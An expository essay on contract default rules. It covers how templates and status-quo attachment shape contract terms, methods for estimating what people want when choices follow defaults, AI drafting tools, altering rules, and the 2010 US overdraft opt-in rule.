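The template settled whether these contracts had a forum clause, even though people kept saying they wanted one. The lawyers Nyarko interviewed expected nearly every important contract to have one and called leaving it out "sloppy" and "borderline malpractice", yet some of them often left it out themselves. A former general counsel of a large company said he would always want to specify the forum. None of this shows that clients came to prefer contracts without the clause. Korobkin's students, by contrast, put a higher price on a term when it was already in the form.

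Nyarko suggests that law firms either have too little incentive to work on this clause or overlook it. His data cannot separate these explanations or rule out that some clients did not care. To find out, a researcher would have to ask clients what they want before they see a draft, then compare their answers with what they sign.

A lawmaker who judges a legal default by the contracts people write faces the same difficulty. Suppose a state makes carriers fully liable for delays, and 90% of shipping contracts still limit liability. If those contracts all began from a trade form that already limited liability, the lawmaker can learn very little from the 90% about what carriers and shippers want, including whether they dislike the new rule. The lawmaker could learn more from contracts that did not start from the form, or from what happened if the trade association changed its form while the law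 stayed the same.

Lawyers may even keep a clause after a court has shown its risks. Government bonds commonly contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), under which the bond ranks equally with the government's other debts. In 2000 a court in Brussels accepted a hedge fund's argument that this wording barred Peru from paying other creditors unless it paid the fund too. On that reading, one creditor who rejects a debt settlement can block payments to everyone who accepted it. Yet lawyers kept using the wording in new bonds, as the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott describe in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012).

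Learning benefits explain this poorly, because the best-known ruling on the clause had made it more dangerous for governments. Other scholars have offered reasons to keep it. Mark Wright argued that some versions might protect creditors if the institutions around government debt change. Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem suggested that vague wording lets the parties adjust how likely a debt restructuring is to break down. Nyarko distrusts such explanations because scholars can construct one for almost any clause that survives. One young lawyer gave Gulati and Scott a simpler reason for leaving the wording alone, which was faith in the template.

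Government bonds are also unusual contracts because the government and the banks that sell the bonds settle the terms, and most investors buy later without negotiating. The survival of a clause is therefore poor evidence of what investors want. In *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution* (2013), Stephen Choi and colleagues found that templates for government bonds changed only after outside shocks and innovation by leading law firms.

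### How a clause affects events it does not cover

A written term can also influence bargaining over something the contract leaves open. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue that a clause about one event changes what each side feels entitled to if a different event occurs. The parties may therefore do better to leave the clause out, even if it would cost nothing to write.

In the model, a buyer and a seller always want to trade a basic product. In some events they also want to trade an extra, because it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. A court can verify only some of these events. The parties can write a contract for the basic product alone and renegotiate whenever they want the extra. Or they can add a clause requiring the seller to supply the extra at a fixed charge if a verifiable event occurs.

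Renegotiating loses value because each side is biased in its own favour. If the extra brings a joint gain of *G*, each side feels entitled to ½(1 + *β*)*G*, where *β* is at least 0 and less than 1. Their claims add up to (1 + *β*)*G*, which is *βG* more than there is to share. A side that gets less than it feels entitled to performs grudgingly, keeping to the letter of the contract but not its spirit. The other side then loses a fraction *θ* of the shortfall, so the total loss is *θβG*. If *β* is 0, both sides think an equal split is fair and they lose nothing.

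Even two such reasonable parties can disagree once they add a clause. In an invented example, a shipper and a carrier agree on ordinary delivery, with refrigeration for an extra £10 whenever the weather service declares a heat wave.

| Event | Value to shipper | Cost to carrier | Shipper's gain at £10 | Carrier's gain at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild heat wave | £10 | £4 | £0 | £6 |
| Severe heat wave | £16 | £10 | £6 | £0 |

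One day a road closure makes refrigeration worth £20 to the shipper, and providing it would cost the carrier £10. The contract does not mention road closures. Without the heat-wave clause, the two would split the £10 gain equally. With it, the shipper points to the severe heat wave, when the clause would have brought it a gain of £6, and asks for that plus half of the other £4. The carrier points to the mild heat wave and reasons the same way. Each now feels entitled to £8, so their claims exceed the gain by £6. If every pound of disappointment costs the other side 50p, the clause has caused a loss of £3.

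A clause still prevents arguments about the event it covers, but Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that leaving it out is better when the parties have similar ideas of a fair split. Leaving it out can also be better when their ideas differ, if the clause covers events so unlike each other that they suggest very different shares.

The clause in this example changes what the shipper regards as a fair price, even though refrigeration is worth £20 to the shipper either way. That change can still mislead a court trying to work out what the parties would have agreed. If asked after the road closure, both parties would give answers influenced by the heat-wave clause. This is only a theory so far, because the model assumes the sense of entitlement, which an experiment would have to demonstrate.

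### First drafts from AI tools

An AI tool that writes first drafts of contracts could influence many companies the way one law firm's template influenced Huron's deals. If a few tools wrote most first drafts, contracts might become more alike without anyone wanting them to. Research from 2026 is relevant to this possibility but does not test it directly.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one about what would happen if some event occurred. They then described such an event and asked readers to predict the missing term. Laypeople were right about half the time (twice as often as chance), practising lawyers 59% of the time, and large language models 88% of the time. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something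 unusual.

These figures suggest how a tool could standardize terms. Suppose a clause has two possible versions, and 80 out of 100 pairs of companies want the standard one. A tool that guesses correctly for 95% of these pairs and 60% of the others would propose the standard version to 76 of the 80 pairs that want it and 8 of the 20 that don't, for a total of 84 contracts. If nobody changed the draft, the standard version would appear in only four more contracts than if every pair got the version it wanted, but eight of the 20 pairs that wanted the other version would not get it.

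The pull toward standard terms could be stronger when a tool writes a contract from a short request. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about a third of the models' success came from the contract's specific language and the rest from general expectations about such deals. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract. But the models did not just repeat standard terms. When the researchers rewrote parts of a contract to favour the other side, the predictions shifted toward that side.

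Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts could use such predictions as evidence of what the parties would have agreed. But the test measures whether a model can recover a contract's terms, and Nyarko's results show that those terms may come from a template. A model trained on many similar contracts can predict a clause that neither client considered. Arbel and Hoffman chose terms that the parties had negotiated, which reduces this problem in their test but not in ordinary use. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name the AI model that will help fill any gaps. If law firms treat these clauses as they treat forum clauses, whoever writes the first draft may end up choosing the model.

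Other work tests how well AI tools draft. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) evaluates four smaller models on 22 types of clause, scoring each clause on nine dimensions that include legal soundness and risk allocation. None of these dimensions covers how similar the drafts are to one another, so a tool could score well on all nine while giving every company the same liability clause.

Researchers could use Nyarko's method to test whether final contracts follow an AI tool's draft more closely than they follow the usual practice of the lawyers who receive it. They could test whether the draft also changes what people want by repeating Korobkin's form experiment with two AI drafts, one that limits liability and one that doesn't, and asking lawyers to price the difference.

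## Estimating what people want when their choices follow the default

Lawmakers who want a default to match most people's wishes usually look at how many people replace the current one. The law professor J. Hoult Verkerke did this in 1995 for employment at will, the American default that lets an employer dismiss a worker at any time for any reason. Only about 15% of employers and workers contracted around this rule, so Verkerke concluded that it was the right majoritarian default. Korobkin calls this a textbook example of the usual method. He considers the method unreliable, since some of the other 85% may favour at-will employment only because it is the default.

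### What an opt-out rate leaves out

Verkerke's figure shows that about 15% wanted another arrangement, such as protection against dismissal without just cause, enough to write it into the contract. It doesn't show what the others would do if the law required just cause unless the contract said otherwise. Perhaps 80% would then contract for at-will employment, which would mean it suits most people. Or perhaps only 10% would, and 75% would keep whichever rule the law supplied.

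Many workers may also not know what the default is. Sunstein cites research by Pauline Kim showing that employees generally believe the law already forbids dismissal without cause. Someone who believes this has no reason to bargain for protection, so their silence doesn't mean they accept the actual rule.

*Which Way To Nudge* (Goldin, 2015) shows why it is not enough to measure the opt-out rate under each default and choose the default that fewer people leave. In its example, a sandwich shop offers each customer a free apple or orange and has room for only one basket near the till. When the apples are near the till, 80% of customers take an apple. When the oranges are there, 40% take an apple. Fewer customers reject the nearer fruit when it is apples (20%) than when it is oranges (40%), so under this rule the shop would put the apples near the till.

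But 40% of customers take an apple wherever the baskets are, and 20% always take an orange. The position of the baskets affects only the remaining 40%, who take whichever fruit is nearer. These customers never opt out, so the comparison contains no information about which fruit they prefer, and all of them might prefer oranges.

Contracts pose a further problem because two parties have to agree. In the Amsterdam experiment on breach remedies, defaults often survived because partners disagreed, and anyone who counted only the final contracts could mistake that disagreement for the lack of a firm view. To learn what people want, a researcher should ask each side separately.

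### Asking people to choose without a default

The most direct way to find out what people want is to remove the default and require them to choose, which economists call active choice. It may be too burdensome to impose on everyone, but a lawmaker could try it on a random sample. Korobkin's neutral version of the attorneys' fees question did this on a small scale.

The method assumes that people see neither option as the status quo, which Goldin points out is hard to arrange. A new employee who has never had a retirement plan may see joining one as a change, while another who had a plan in her last job may see it as continuing as before. Removing the official default can then hide the bias without eliminating it. In one company that required employees to choose, those who gave no answer still ended up without a plan, so non-enrollment was still the default.

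People must also understand the options well enough to choose the one that suits them. Goldin suggests giving people in the sample more time, better information or a session with a financial adviser.

Even a perfect version of active choice measures the preferences of all customers together. Suppose the position of the baskets makes no difference to two-thirds of customers, and 70% of these prefer apples, while only 40% of the remaining third do. Active choice would show that 60% of all customers prefer apples, although most of the customers whose choice depends on the baskets prefer oranges. Estimating what those customers want requires separating them from the rest.

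### People who choose the same term under either default

Goldin and the economist Daniel Reck found a way to do this even if each person answers only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, set out four assumptions:

1. Which default a person faces is unrelated to what that person wants or how they respond to defaults. Random assignment guarantees this.
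2. The default does not change which option a person prefers.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under either default really prefers it.
4. Nobody rejects an option merely because it is the default.

The fees experiment illustrates the method. Each student faced one of two defaults: each side pays its own lawyers, or the loser pays for both. Let *L* be the share of students who would choose "loser pays" under either default, *P* the share who would choose "pay your own" under either, and *F* the share who would follow the default. The shares add up to 1.

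When "pay your own" is the default, both its firm supporters and the people who follow the default choose it. Only firm supporters of "loser pays" choose "loser pays", so the share who choose it is *L*. Similarly, the share who choose "pay your own" when "loser pays" is the default is *P*. In the experiment, *L* was 41% and *P* was 28%, which leaves 31% for *F*, the share who follow the default.

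| Type of student | Share | Choice when "pay your own" is the default | Choice when "loser pays" is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly for "loser pays" | 41% | Loser pays | Loser pays |
| Firmly for "pay your own" | 28% | Pay your own | Pay your own |
| Follows the default | 31% | Pay your own | Loser pays |

The consistent choosers, who would give the same answer either way, make up 69% of the students. The share of them who favour "loser pays" is

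*L*/(*L* + *P*) = 41/69 ≈ 60%.

The calculation gives only the size of each group. No one can tell which students are consistent, because a student who accepted the default might be a firm supporter or a follower.

The second assumption restates the preference-exogeneity assumption, but the method is still useful for studying defaults that change preferences because the 60% does not depend on it. A student who would choose "loser pays" under either default favours it under both, even if the default affects how strongly. The assumption matters only for claims about what the 31% want.

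The fourth assumption would fail if some students were contrarians who always rejected the default. They would add equally to *L* and *P*, which would move the estimate towards one half. If 10% of the students were contrarians, the true shares of firm supporters would be 31% and 18%, and 64% of the consistent choosers would favour "loser pays". Apart from chance, contrarians can therefore only make the 60% estimate too low.

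A mistake that people make under both defaults is harder to deal with. A lawyer who overestimates the client's chances in court may recommend "loser pays" whatever the default is. The method would count this recommendation as a real preference.

### Why the neutral group gave a different answer

In Korobkin's neutral group, 65% favoured "pay your own", while about 60% of the consistent choosers favoured "loser pays". Both figures could be right, because the neutral group also includes people who would follow a default if given one. If all these followers really preferred "pay your own", 59% of the students (28% plus 31%) would prefer it.

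However, 59% is the most that the method allows, and the neutral group exceeded it. Goldin gives a formula for combining the two kinds of evidence. The share of followers who prefer "loser pays" should be

(share choosing it with no default − *L*)/*F* = (35 − 41)/31 ≈ −19%.

A negative share is impossible, so at least one assumption has failed or chance has distorted the figures. The neutral group may have treated the familiar American rule as its default, as Korobkin suspected. But chance alone could easily explain the result, because that group had only 17 students. If one more student had chosen "loser pays", the estimate would have been zero, and if three more had, it would have been 38%.

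The other estimates are almost as uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of followers runs from about zero to 62%. For the share of consistent choosers who favour "loser pays", it runs from about 37% to 82%, so the experiment doesn't show which rule most of them prefer.

To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 360 students under each default. Learning what the followers want is harder because the formula divides one small difference by another. If the followers were evenly split, estimating their preference to within 10 points would take about 1,400 students in each of three groups.

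### A retirement plan with thousands of employees

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49% before the change to 86% after it. Under their assumptions, 49% would join under either default, 14% would stay out under either, and 37% would follow the default. Among the 63% who would make the same choice under either default, about 78% therefore preferred to join. The sample included nearly 10,000 employees, so this estimate is accurate to within about 1 percentage point if the assumptions hold. Employees were not randomly assigned to a default, but those hired before and after the change were similar in age, pay and other recorded characteristics.

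Goldin and Reck had no neutral group, so they had to use people who resembled the followers to infer what the followers wanted. An example in Goldin's earlier essay shows why resemblance matters.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all employees | 60% | 40% |
| Join when they must sign up | 56% | 16% |
| Join when enrolled automatically | 66% | 76% |
| Follow the default | 10% | 60% |
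| Consistent choosers who prefer to join | 62% | 40% |

Among all consistent choosers, 57% prefer to join. But 80% of the followers are non-graduates, because they follow the default much more often than graduates do. If followers want the same as consistent choosers with the same education, only 44% of followers prefer to join. A default based on the consistent choosers alone would go against what most followers want.

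In the real company, lower-paid employees were more likely to follow the default, and the lower-paid employees who chose consistently were less likely to want the plan. Goldin and Reck compared employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 71% of followers preferred to join. Their estimate fell to 56% under a model in which people follow the default when they have little to gain from leaving it. Without assumptions of this kind, the figure could be anything from zero to 100%, so even with thousands of employees, the answer depends heavily on which theory of followers' behaviour is right.

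Goldin and Reck suggest getting better evidence by weakening the default's influence on some people. In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If simpler privacy controls, given to a random half of customers, changed these figures to 45% and 50%, the share who follow the default would fall from 25% to 5%. Of the 20% who stopped following it, a quarter would now allow the use of their data under either default, and three-quarters would refuse. This would show what some of the original followers want, but those who still follow the default may want something else.

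### When there was no preference to uncover

All these methods assume that followers prefer one option and that the default hides this preference. Hausman (2022) objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that this assumption conflicts with a main finding of behavioural economics, that people lack a stable ranking of their options. On this view, people construct many of their preferences while answering the question, using whatever the situation suggests, including the default. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this possibility and write that, for anyone who thinks followers have no preference that should count, the analysis stops at the consistent choosers' preferences.

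The retirement data fit either view. Sunstein reports that most employees at the company stayed at its automatic contribution rate of 3% of pay, which fewer than 10% of earlier employees had picked. Most of them are unlikely to have wanted exactly 3% all along. But some may have preferred a different rate and not got round to asking for it.

Researchers could look for a hidden preference by asking people to choose without a default and varying something trivial, such as which option comes first. If people who would follow a default also tend to choose according to the order of the options, they may have no stable preference. Asking the same person repeatedly is less informative, because the first answer can create the preference that later answers repeat. The students in Dhingra's study, for example, mostly stuck to the level of generosity that their first default had prompted.

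If people who follow a default have no earlier preference, even the usual economic argument for choosing a default can fail. In Sunstein's example, workers without job security would pay $200 to get it, and employers would demand $250 to grant it, so they make no deal and employment stays at will. If the law gives workers job security, they demand $300 to give it up, and employers will pay only $250, so the workers keep it. Both outcomes are efficient because no further trade would benefit both sides. Sunstein concludes that lawmakers can't use efficiency to decide which default to choose, because there is no "prelegal" preference to satisfy. He doesn't expect considering distribution to help much either, since employers can respond to a new right by paying lower wages.

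The argument is sound, but, as with the miller and the carrier, it applies only when the employer's cost lies between the workers' two prices. Korobkin also disputes that two efficient outcomes must be equally good. Parties may act sensibly when they keep a default they have grown attached to, but they might have been even better off if lawmakers had chosen the other default, since they could then have had both the more profitable term and the comfort of the status quo. To apply this to Sunstein's example, a lawmaker has to decide what job security is worth to workers, because granting it loses $50 overall if it is worth $200 and gains $50 if it is worth $300.

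The answer depends on what explains the extra $100. If the explanation is the pain of giving up a right, workers feel that pain only when they lose the right, so it isn't a reason to grant the right. The pen experiment gives some support to this explanation, since owners held on to their pens without rating them as more attractive. Sunstein suspects that bargaining habits and confusion explain much of the gap. A worker who turns down $12,000 for two weeks of vacation may not notice that keeping the two weeks costs her $12,000. In such cases he considers the lower figure, willingness to pay, the better guide. If job security instead lets workers plan their lives with less worry, the higher figure may reflect a real benefit.

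### Informed choice, later satisfaction and welfare

One response to the problem is to count only well-informed choices. The law professors Liscow and Markovits propose briefing representative samples of ordinary people on the evidence, including evidence about their own biases, and letting them decide what policymakers should do. This would help people who follow a default because they can't tell which option suits them. It may not help people whose preference comes from the default itself, since disclosure did not weaken defaults in experiments by Steffel and colleagues. If people have no view before the briefing, they may form one based on how the organisers present the evidence.

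A related proposal is to ask what people would choose if they had all the relevant information and no biases. The economist Robert Sugden objects that this is "straightforwardly paternalistic", a charge that Sunstein rejects in a later essay. Sugden's objection is strongest when people have no settled view, because an expert must then decide which of their possible choices counts as unbiased.

Another reply is to check whether people are satisfied afterwards, but this can mislead when people come to like whatever they have. Sunstein mentions a survey in which almost all workers at unionised firms were satisfied with their union and did not want a change. He notes that the union had become the default for most of them, and nobody can tell how much of their satisfaction came from that.

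Satisfaction is more useful when a researcher measures it under both defaults. If 80% of workers are content with job security and 80% of similar workers are content without it, the figures are not evidence for either default. If only 55% are content without it, the figures are evidence for making job security the default. There was a difference of this kind in the search-engine trial, where a period of use won people over to Bing but not to Google.

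A lawmaker could also try to measure directly how each default affects people's lives. Sunstein suggests indicators such as health and longevity, but admits that it would be very hard to separate a default's effect on them from the effects of everything else. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein argues that measures of happiness ignore other things people care about, that measures based on preferences pay too little attention to bias, and that lists of objective goods understate how much people differ.

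In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) show that retirement saving is a harder case than Sunstein suggested in 2002. He treated it as relatively easy because a default that raises saving helps workers who hardly miss the money from their pay. Bernheim and his coauthors calculated the best default contribution under several explanations of why employees keep the default, including the effort of leaving it, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (judging other rates by comparison with the default). They also varied which of an employee's choices counted as evidence of what is good for that employee.

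Depending on these assumptions, almost any default rate could be best. Bernheim and colleagues nevertheless found fairly robust arguments for setting the default at either the highest contribution rate that the employer matches or zero. Choosing between them depends on evidence about why employees keep the default. A welfare measure also requires a decision about which of people's choices to trust as evidence of what they want.

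### What remains of the hypothetical-bargain test

The hypothetical-bargain test has a single answer when both parties want the same term under any default. It also has one when the default merely hides what they want, though a court may be unable to discover it. But when what they want depends on the default, the test has no single answer until someone specifies which term they start from.

A court could complete it by imagining that they start from neither. Korobkin says that lawmakers looking for a majoritarian default have to imagine a world without defaults, and warns that they are likely to get it wrong. The economist Michael Woodford compares this reasoning to the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to judge social arrangements by what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance". The comparison suggests that even if the no-default choice reveals no deeper preference, a court has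 a reason to use it, because it doesn't favour whichever rule already exists. But a court that uses it for this reason is relying on an idea of fairness, and shouldn't claim to have found out what the parties really wanted.

Whichever rule a lawmaker picks can also pass the majoritarian version of the test. In the fees experiment, each rule had majority support when it was the default. A stricter version would require more than half of people to choose a term when it is not the default. If a term passes and the method's assumptions hold, most people want it, regardless of what those who follow the default prefer. Neither fees rule passed, since 41% and 28% of people chose them when they were not the default. Joining the retirement plan narrowly failed, since 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up.

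## Choosing a default and the rules for leaving it

When no term passes that stricter test, a lawmaker still has to decide what happens if a contract doesn't address an issue. The lawmaker can pick a fixed term anyway, let a court fit the term to the parties, refuse to enforce contracts that omit it, make people choose, or give different people different defaults. The lawmaker also has to decide how people can leave the default, which can matter as much as the default itself.

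### Why keeping a default may not be best for the parties

Korobkin argues that parties can be right to keep a default they have grown attached to, even if they would have been better off with another. He compares them to typists using a QWERTY keyboard. The layout once stopped typewriter keys from sticking. Better layouts now exist, but the effort of switching would outweigh the benefit.

Suppose full liability is worth 4 shillings more per shipment to a miller and carrier together than limited liability, and that giving up whichever term is the default feels to them like losing 5 shillings.

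| Default | Joint value if they keep it | Joint value if they switch |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 0 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Full liability | 4 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

If limited liability is the default, the pair are right to keep it, so it is what Korobkin calls a local optimum. But they would have been 4 shillings better off if the default had been full liability, the global optimum. To choose that default, the lawmaker must know the 4 shillings, a value that doesn't depend on the default and is hard to measure.

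By the same reasoning, when parties do replace a default, their gain must have exceeded the sum of the cost of bargaining, the value of any secret they gave away by raising the subject, and their attachment to the default. Since parties will tend to keep a default that is only slightly worse than the alternative, Korobkin suggests thinking of defaults as "quasi-immutable".

Attachment to default terms undermines penalty defaults most. Suppose the law limits a carrier's liability so that a miller with unusually large losses will speak up. Full liability would make the two of them 7 shillings better off, and bargaining and disclosure would cost 3, so without attachment the miller would ask for full liability. If attachment adds another 5, he stays silent and the carrier never learns that his shipment needs extra care. Korobkin notes that lawmakers can often tell in advance where bargaining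 will be expensive, for example in contracts with many parties, but not where attachment will be strong.

He therefore prefers majoritarian defaults to penalty defaults, because fewer parties need to leave them. But attachment makes the majority's wishes harder to identify, since a low opt-out rate no longer shows that parties approve of the default. He proposes two ways around this problem.

### Leaving the term to a court

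A tailored default varies with the parties to the contract. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that governs sales of goods in most of the United States, supplies a "reasonable" price or delivery time when a contract names none. If a dispute arises, a court decides what is reasonable for those parties.

Korobkin drafts a similar rule for late shipments. A carrier that breaks its contract would owe whatever damages are reasonable in the circumstances, taking into account which side was better placed to prevent the loss or insure against it. During negotiations, neither party knows whether a court would impose full or limited liability, so neither has a definite term to become attached to. They can agree on the term that suits them if bargaining is easy, or leave the gap for the court if it is difficult.

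This rule also reduces the need to find out what the parties wanted. A court can compare the cost of a spare shaft with the cost of a faster wagon without asking which term either side would have preferred under a different default.

The drawback is uncertainty. A carrier that doesn't know whether it is insuring its customers can't set its charges accurately, and each dispute needs its own investigation. The uncertainty may also fade, because once courts have held carriers fully liable in a dozen similar cases, lawyers will treat full liability as the rule, and negotiators may become attached to it.

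All three of Korobkin's scenarios used fixed defaults, so his experiments don't show that tailoring works. He accepts that parties might treat an industry's usual practice as the status quo instead, but thinks this would still be an improvement, because a practice that developed within an industry probably suits its members better than a general rule. However, a tailored default has no effect when a contract starts from a form with its own clause, and his students favoured the form's clause over the legal rule.

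### Refusing to enforce the contract

Korobkin's other remedy is a nonenforcement default, under which a court refuses to enforce a contract that omits the term. Under the UCC, for example, courts won't enforce a contract for goods that doesn't state a quantity. Almost everyone who makes a contract wants it to be enforceable, so even people who usually keep defaults will state the term.

Some evidence suggests that people leave a default they strongly dislike. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) describes a British savings plan that took an unusually high 12% of employees' pay by default. After a year, only about a quarter of them were still contributing at that rate. But lower-paid employees were more likely to stay, so the people who stick with a harsh default may be those who can least afford it.

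Forcing parties to write a term also doesn't guarantee that they choose it with an open mind. Korobkin's neutral version of the attorneys' fees question used a nonenforcement default, since no court would hear a dispute unless the contract specified who paid the lawyers. Most students still chose the familiar American rule.

He chooses between the two remedies by asking how likely the event is and how noticeable the term is. Nonenforcement suits terms that matter in every contract and few people would forget. Tailoring suits terms about rare events, because parties often overlook them and courts seldom have to supply them. Invented figures for 1,000 contracts show why. If a missing term makes a contract unenforceable, a party uses this to escape in one of every ten such contracts, at a cost of £5,000. A court case to supply a term costs £2,000.

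| Missing term | Remedy | Contracts with a gap | What happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Nonenforcement | 10 | 1 escape | £5,000 |
| Quantity | Tailoring | 200 | 50 court cases | £100,000 |
| Excuse for impossibility | Nonenforcement | 300 | 30 escapes | £150,000 |
| Excuse for impossibility | Tailoring | 600 | 6 court cases | £12,000 |

The threat of nonenforcement leads nearly everyone to write down a quantity, but many still forget to say what happens if a flood closes the road. If courts filled in missing terms instead, they would constantly have to supply quantities but would rarely have to decide about the flood.

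Korobkin points out that American contract law mostly uses tailored defaults, which fits the view that lawmakers have been responding to attachment without saying so. He calls this evidence weak because ordinary bargaining costs could explain the same pattern.

### Making people choose

Outside commercial contracts, the usual way to force a decision is active choice. An employer might refuse to complete a new worker's paperwork until she has said whether she wants two extra weeks of vacation. Requiring everyone to choose has to be worth the time it takes. Sunstein weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from the mistakes that people would otherwise suffer.

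Active choice overcomes procrastination and lets people with different needs choose differently. It also protects them from a default set by someone ill-informed or self-interested. But most customers would be annoyed to have to choose every setting on a new phone, and they might choose worse than an expert would. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that richer people have many decisions "taken care" of for them, while the poor must be responsible for everything. Requiring more decisions can add to the burden on the poor.

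A form's wording can also bring back the influence that active choice is supposed to remove. In a study by Punam Keller and colleagues that Sunstein describes, people imagined that their employer recommended a flu shot and might take $50 off their health insurance if they got one. Some could tick a box if they would get the shot. Others had to choose between getting it and not getting it, and significantly more of them said they would. The share was highest when the form made people who refused say that they didn't want to save $50. A lawmaker who requires a choice therefore needs to control the wording or vary it at random.

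### Giving different people different defaults

Personalized defaults are meant to suit people's different needs without making everyone decide. The law professors Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed in 2014 that lawmakers use large collections of personal data to set such defaults. Sunstein gives everyday examples, such as a travel website that saves a customer's seating preference. He also cites a study by Gopi Shah Goda and Colleen Flaherty Manchester, which found that taking employees' ages into account could raise the probability of enrolment in the default retirement plan by 60%.

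Sunstein thinks accurate personalized defaults offer most of the benefits of active choice without the burden, if people can trust whoever sets them. The obstacles he lists are the cost of collecting the data, the loss of privacy, and how little people learn when someone else decides for them.

Defaults that shape preferences can also make a person's past choices a poor guide to which default to give her next. Suppose a worker has had three jobs with two weeks of vacation as the default and never asked for more. Her record suggests that she prefers two weeks, but she may have kept them only because they were the default. A fourth employer who relies on her record will give her the same default, and if she keeps it, her record will look even more consistent. The employer could instead look at what similar workers chose when they had no default or a longer one.

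The main advantage Korobkin claims for a tailored default is that the parties learn its content only after something has gone wrong, so they can't become attached to it beforehand. A personalized default also lacks this advantage, because the worker knows on her first day what vacation she has. And a contract term has to suit both sides, so an employer that knows a great deal about its workers still has only half of the information a lawmaker would need.

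### What it takes to replace a default

Every default comes with a rule about how to replace it. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) calls these "altering rules" and argues that contract scholars had neglected them. For example, the UCC implies a warranty of merchantability, a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller can exclude it either with a clause that mentions the word "merchantability" or by selling the goods "with all faults".

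Leaving a default should not always be as easy as possible, because an easy exit also lets people leave by mistake. Suppose 1,000 workers get two extra weeks of vacation by default, and 200 of them would be better off waiving those weeks for more pay. Each wrong outcome costs a worker £500.

| How to waive | Cost per waiver | Waive rightly | Waive by mistake | Keep the weeks by mistake | Total cost |
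|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick a box | £1 | 190 | 100 | 10 | £55,290 |
| Write out the clause by hand | £20 | 160 | 20 | 40 | £33,600 |
| The same, but it deters more workers | £20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | £62,400 |

The harder procedure is worthwhile in the second row because it prevents 80 mistaken waivers and stops only 30 sensible ones. In the third row it stops 90 sensible ones, so the tick box is better. Ayres sets out the same trade-off in algebra. A more burdensome altering rule is more likely to be worthwhile when leaving by mistake does more harm than staying by mistake, and when the rule mainly stops people who shouldn't leave.

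Extra steps don't always make people think. A borrower who has to initial a mortgage in fifty places will probably stop reading, just as computer users learn to click through warnings. Ayres therefore looks for steps that are harder to do automatically:

- A French ordinance on marine insurance gave effect to clauses that departed from the general rules only if someone had written them by hand.
- Lawmakers could make people pass a short test on what they are giving up. American health researchers already have to answer 14 of 15 questions correctly before they can use patients' records.
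- A court could suggest a clause that cites its own decision. Only a drafter who knows the decision is likely to use it, and the other side can look it up.
- A cooling-off period lets people cancel after signing. Buyers rarely use it, which is what we would expect if people favour whatever will happen when they do nothing.

Lawmakers can also use altering rules to restrict people's choices. If they dislike a term but don't want to ban it, they can make it troublesome to obtain, so that only people with a strong reason will persist. Ayres places such sticky defaults between ordinary defaults and mandatory rules. They make sense when people differ, because a ban would also stop the few for whom the term is worth the trouble.

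None of this removes workers' attachment to the default. The 200 workers who should waive are a fixed group in the table, but if a year of long vacations makes some of them value the time more, fewer of them should waive. Making workers wait a year before they can waive would then prevent hasty decisions and change what some workers decide.

### How banks led customers out of a protective default

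Seemingly strict altering rules can still fail if one side benefits when people leave the default. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) studied what happened after the US Federal Reserve changed the default for bank overdrafts in 2010. Before then, banks let customers overdraw with a debit card and charged an average fee of about $27, equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 7,000% on $20 borrowed for a week. At banks that regulators studied in 2006, 14% of customers paid more than 90% of overdraft fees, and low-income customers were overrepresented among them.

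Under the new default, banks could not charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer agreed to overdraft coverage. Regulators expected most people to keep the default and cited research on automatic enrolment in retirement plans. They also wrote altering rules, which set the conditions for leaving the default. Customers had to receive a separate notice about the fees and then actively agree, and banks had to offer the same account terms to those who refused.

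Many customers agreed anyway, especially those whom the default was supposed to protect. One large bank reported these figures within months of the change:

| Overdrafts per year before the change | Share who agreed to coverage |
|---|---|
| Ten or more | 53% |
| Four to nine | 41% |
| Fewer than four | 21% |

Community banks that offered overdraft coverage reported that 60% of all accounts had it. By one estimate, total revenue from overdraft fees, including fees on checks, fell by less than 15%.

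Banks achieved this mostly within the rules. They let people agree by pressing a button on a cash machine, and they phoned customers who often overdrew. New customers had to tick either "yes" or "no", which replaced the default with an active choice on a form the bank had written. For existing customers, banks could collect consent before the new default took effect. Coverage was still the status quo then, so the old default worked against the new one. One bank's form offered a choice between "keep my account working the same" and changing the account to remove coverage.

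High sign-up rates don't prove that customers made a mistake, since people who often run out of money may have the most use for coverage. Willis cites a 2012 survey in which more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. But among those who had overdrawn more than ten times, only a little over half said so. Nearly half of these heavy users may therefore have wanted coverage, a share perhaps not far below the 53% who signed up at the large bank.

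The better evidence of a problem is that people who signed up for overdraft coverage often didn't want it or didn't understand it. More than half of those who had paid an overdraft fee on a cash withdrawal or card purchase in the past year did not believe they had agreed to coverage. In another survey, by a consumer group, nearly two-thirds of those who had agreed said they did so partly to avoid bouncing checks, although the new default didn't apply to checks. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although there was no such fee, and almost half wanted the bank's marketing to stop.

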